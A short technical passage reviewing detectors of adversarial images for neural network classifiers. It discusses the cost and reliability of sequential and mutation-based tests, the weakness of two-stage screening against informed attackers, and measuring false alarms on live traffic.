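Wang and colleagues report averages of 24 to 48 copies for natural CIFAR-10 images, but their printed settings would require at least 114 to 461 copies to clear an image. The reported savings are therefore uncertain, although the principle is sound. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) applies the same kind of sequential test to randomly altered versions of the model, leaving the input unchanged.

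Another option is to screen every input with a fast test and run a slower one only on those it flags. If the fast test flagged 5% of ImageNet images, EPS-AD would add an average of about 0.12 seconds per image instead of 2.4. However, the system would miss every attack that the fast test missed, and an informed attacker would need to evade only that test.

Roth and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, measured their timings and error rates on standard image collections, not on a service in daily use. A service could start a trial on live traffic by recording alarms without acting on them, to measure the false alarm rate on its own mix of inputs before any user is affected.
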